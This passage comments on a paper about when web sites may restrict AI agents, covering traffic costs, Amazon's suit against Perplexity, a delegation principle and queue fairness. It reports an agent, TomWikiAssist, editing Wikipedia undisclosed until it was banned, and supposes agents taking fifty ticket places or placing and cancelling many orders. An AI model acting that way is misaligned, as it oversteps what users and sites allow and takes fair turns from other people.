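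Sites also have real interests in limiting agents. Some told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one question may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. In March 2026, an agent called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia and writing new articles. Volunteers spotted it, it admitted to being an AI, and Wikipedia banned it. Hundreds of such agents could exhaust the volunteers who check new pages. The law may also give sites more control than the paper argues for. In Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity over agents that shop on Amazon for their users, the emerging standard requires permission from both the user and the site.

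Under the principle of delegation, an agent inherits its user's limits, so a person entitled to one place in the ticket queue can't use software to occupy fifty. The principle works less well for the dozen cafés, because nothing forbids a person from placing twelve orders and cancelling eleven. People don't do this because it is too much trouble, but an agent makes it easy. Pattison and colleagues would let the cafés restrict such agents once there was evidence of harm, but a small café may waste a lot of coffee before it can produce that evidence. Other customers depend on the site to protect their fair turn, which the paper doesn't list among the legitimate grounds for restricting agents, although nothing in its reasoning excludes it.

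Disclosing that fifty requests came from one person would let a site count them as one place in the queue. An anonymous credential would have to preserve that information, for instance by giving each person one token per sale.

Communities can revise queuing norms quickly when they see the need. *Civility as Politeness During COVID-19* describes how vendors at a Seattle farmers' market used tape, chalk and signs at the start of the pandemic to show customers how far apart to stand. Those customers could see the queue and one another, but somebody who misses a ticket by one place cannot see that the fifty places ahead belonged to the same person, and so has no reason to demand a new rule.
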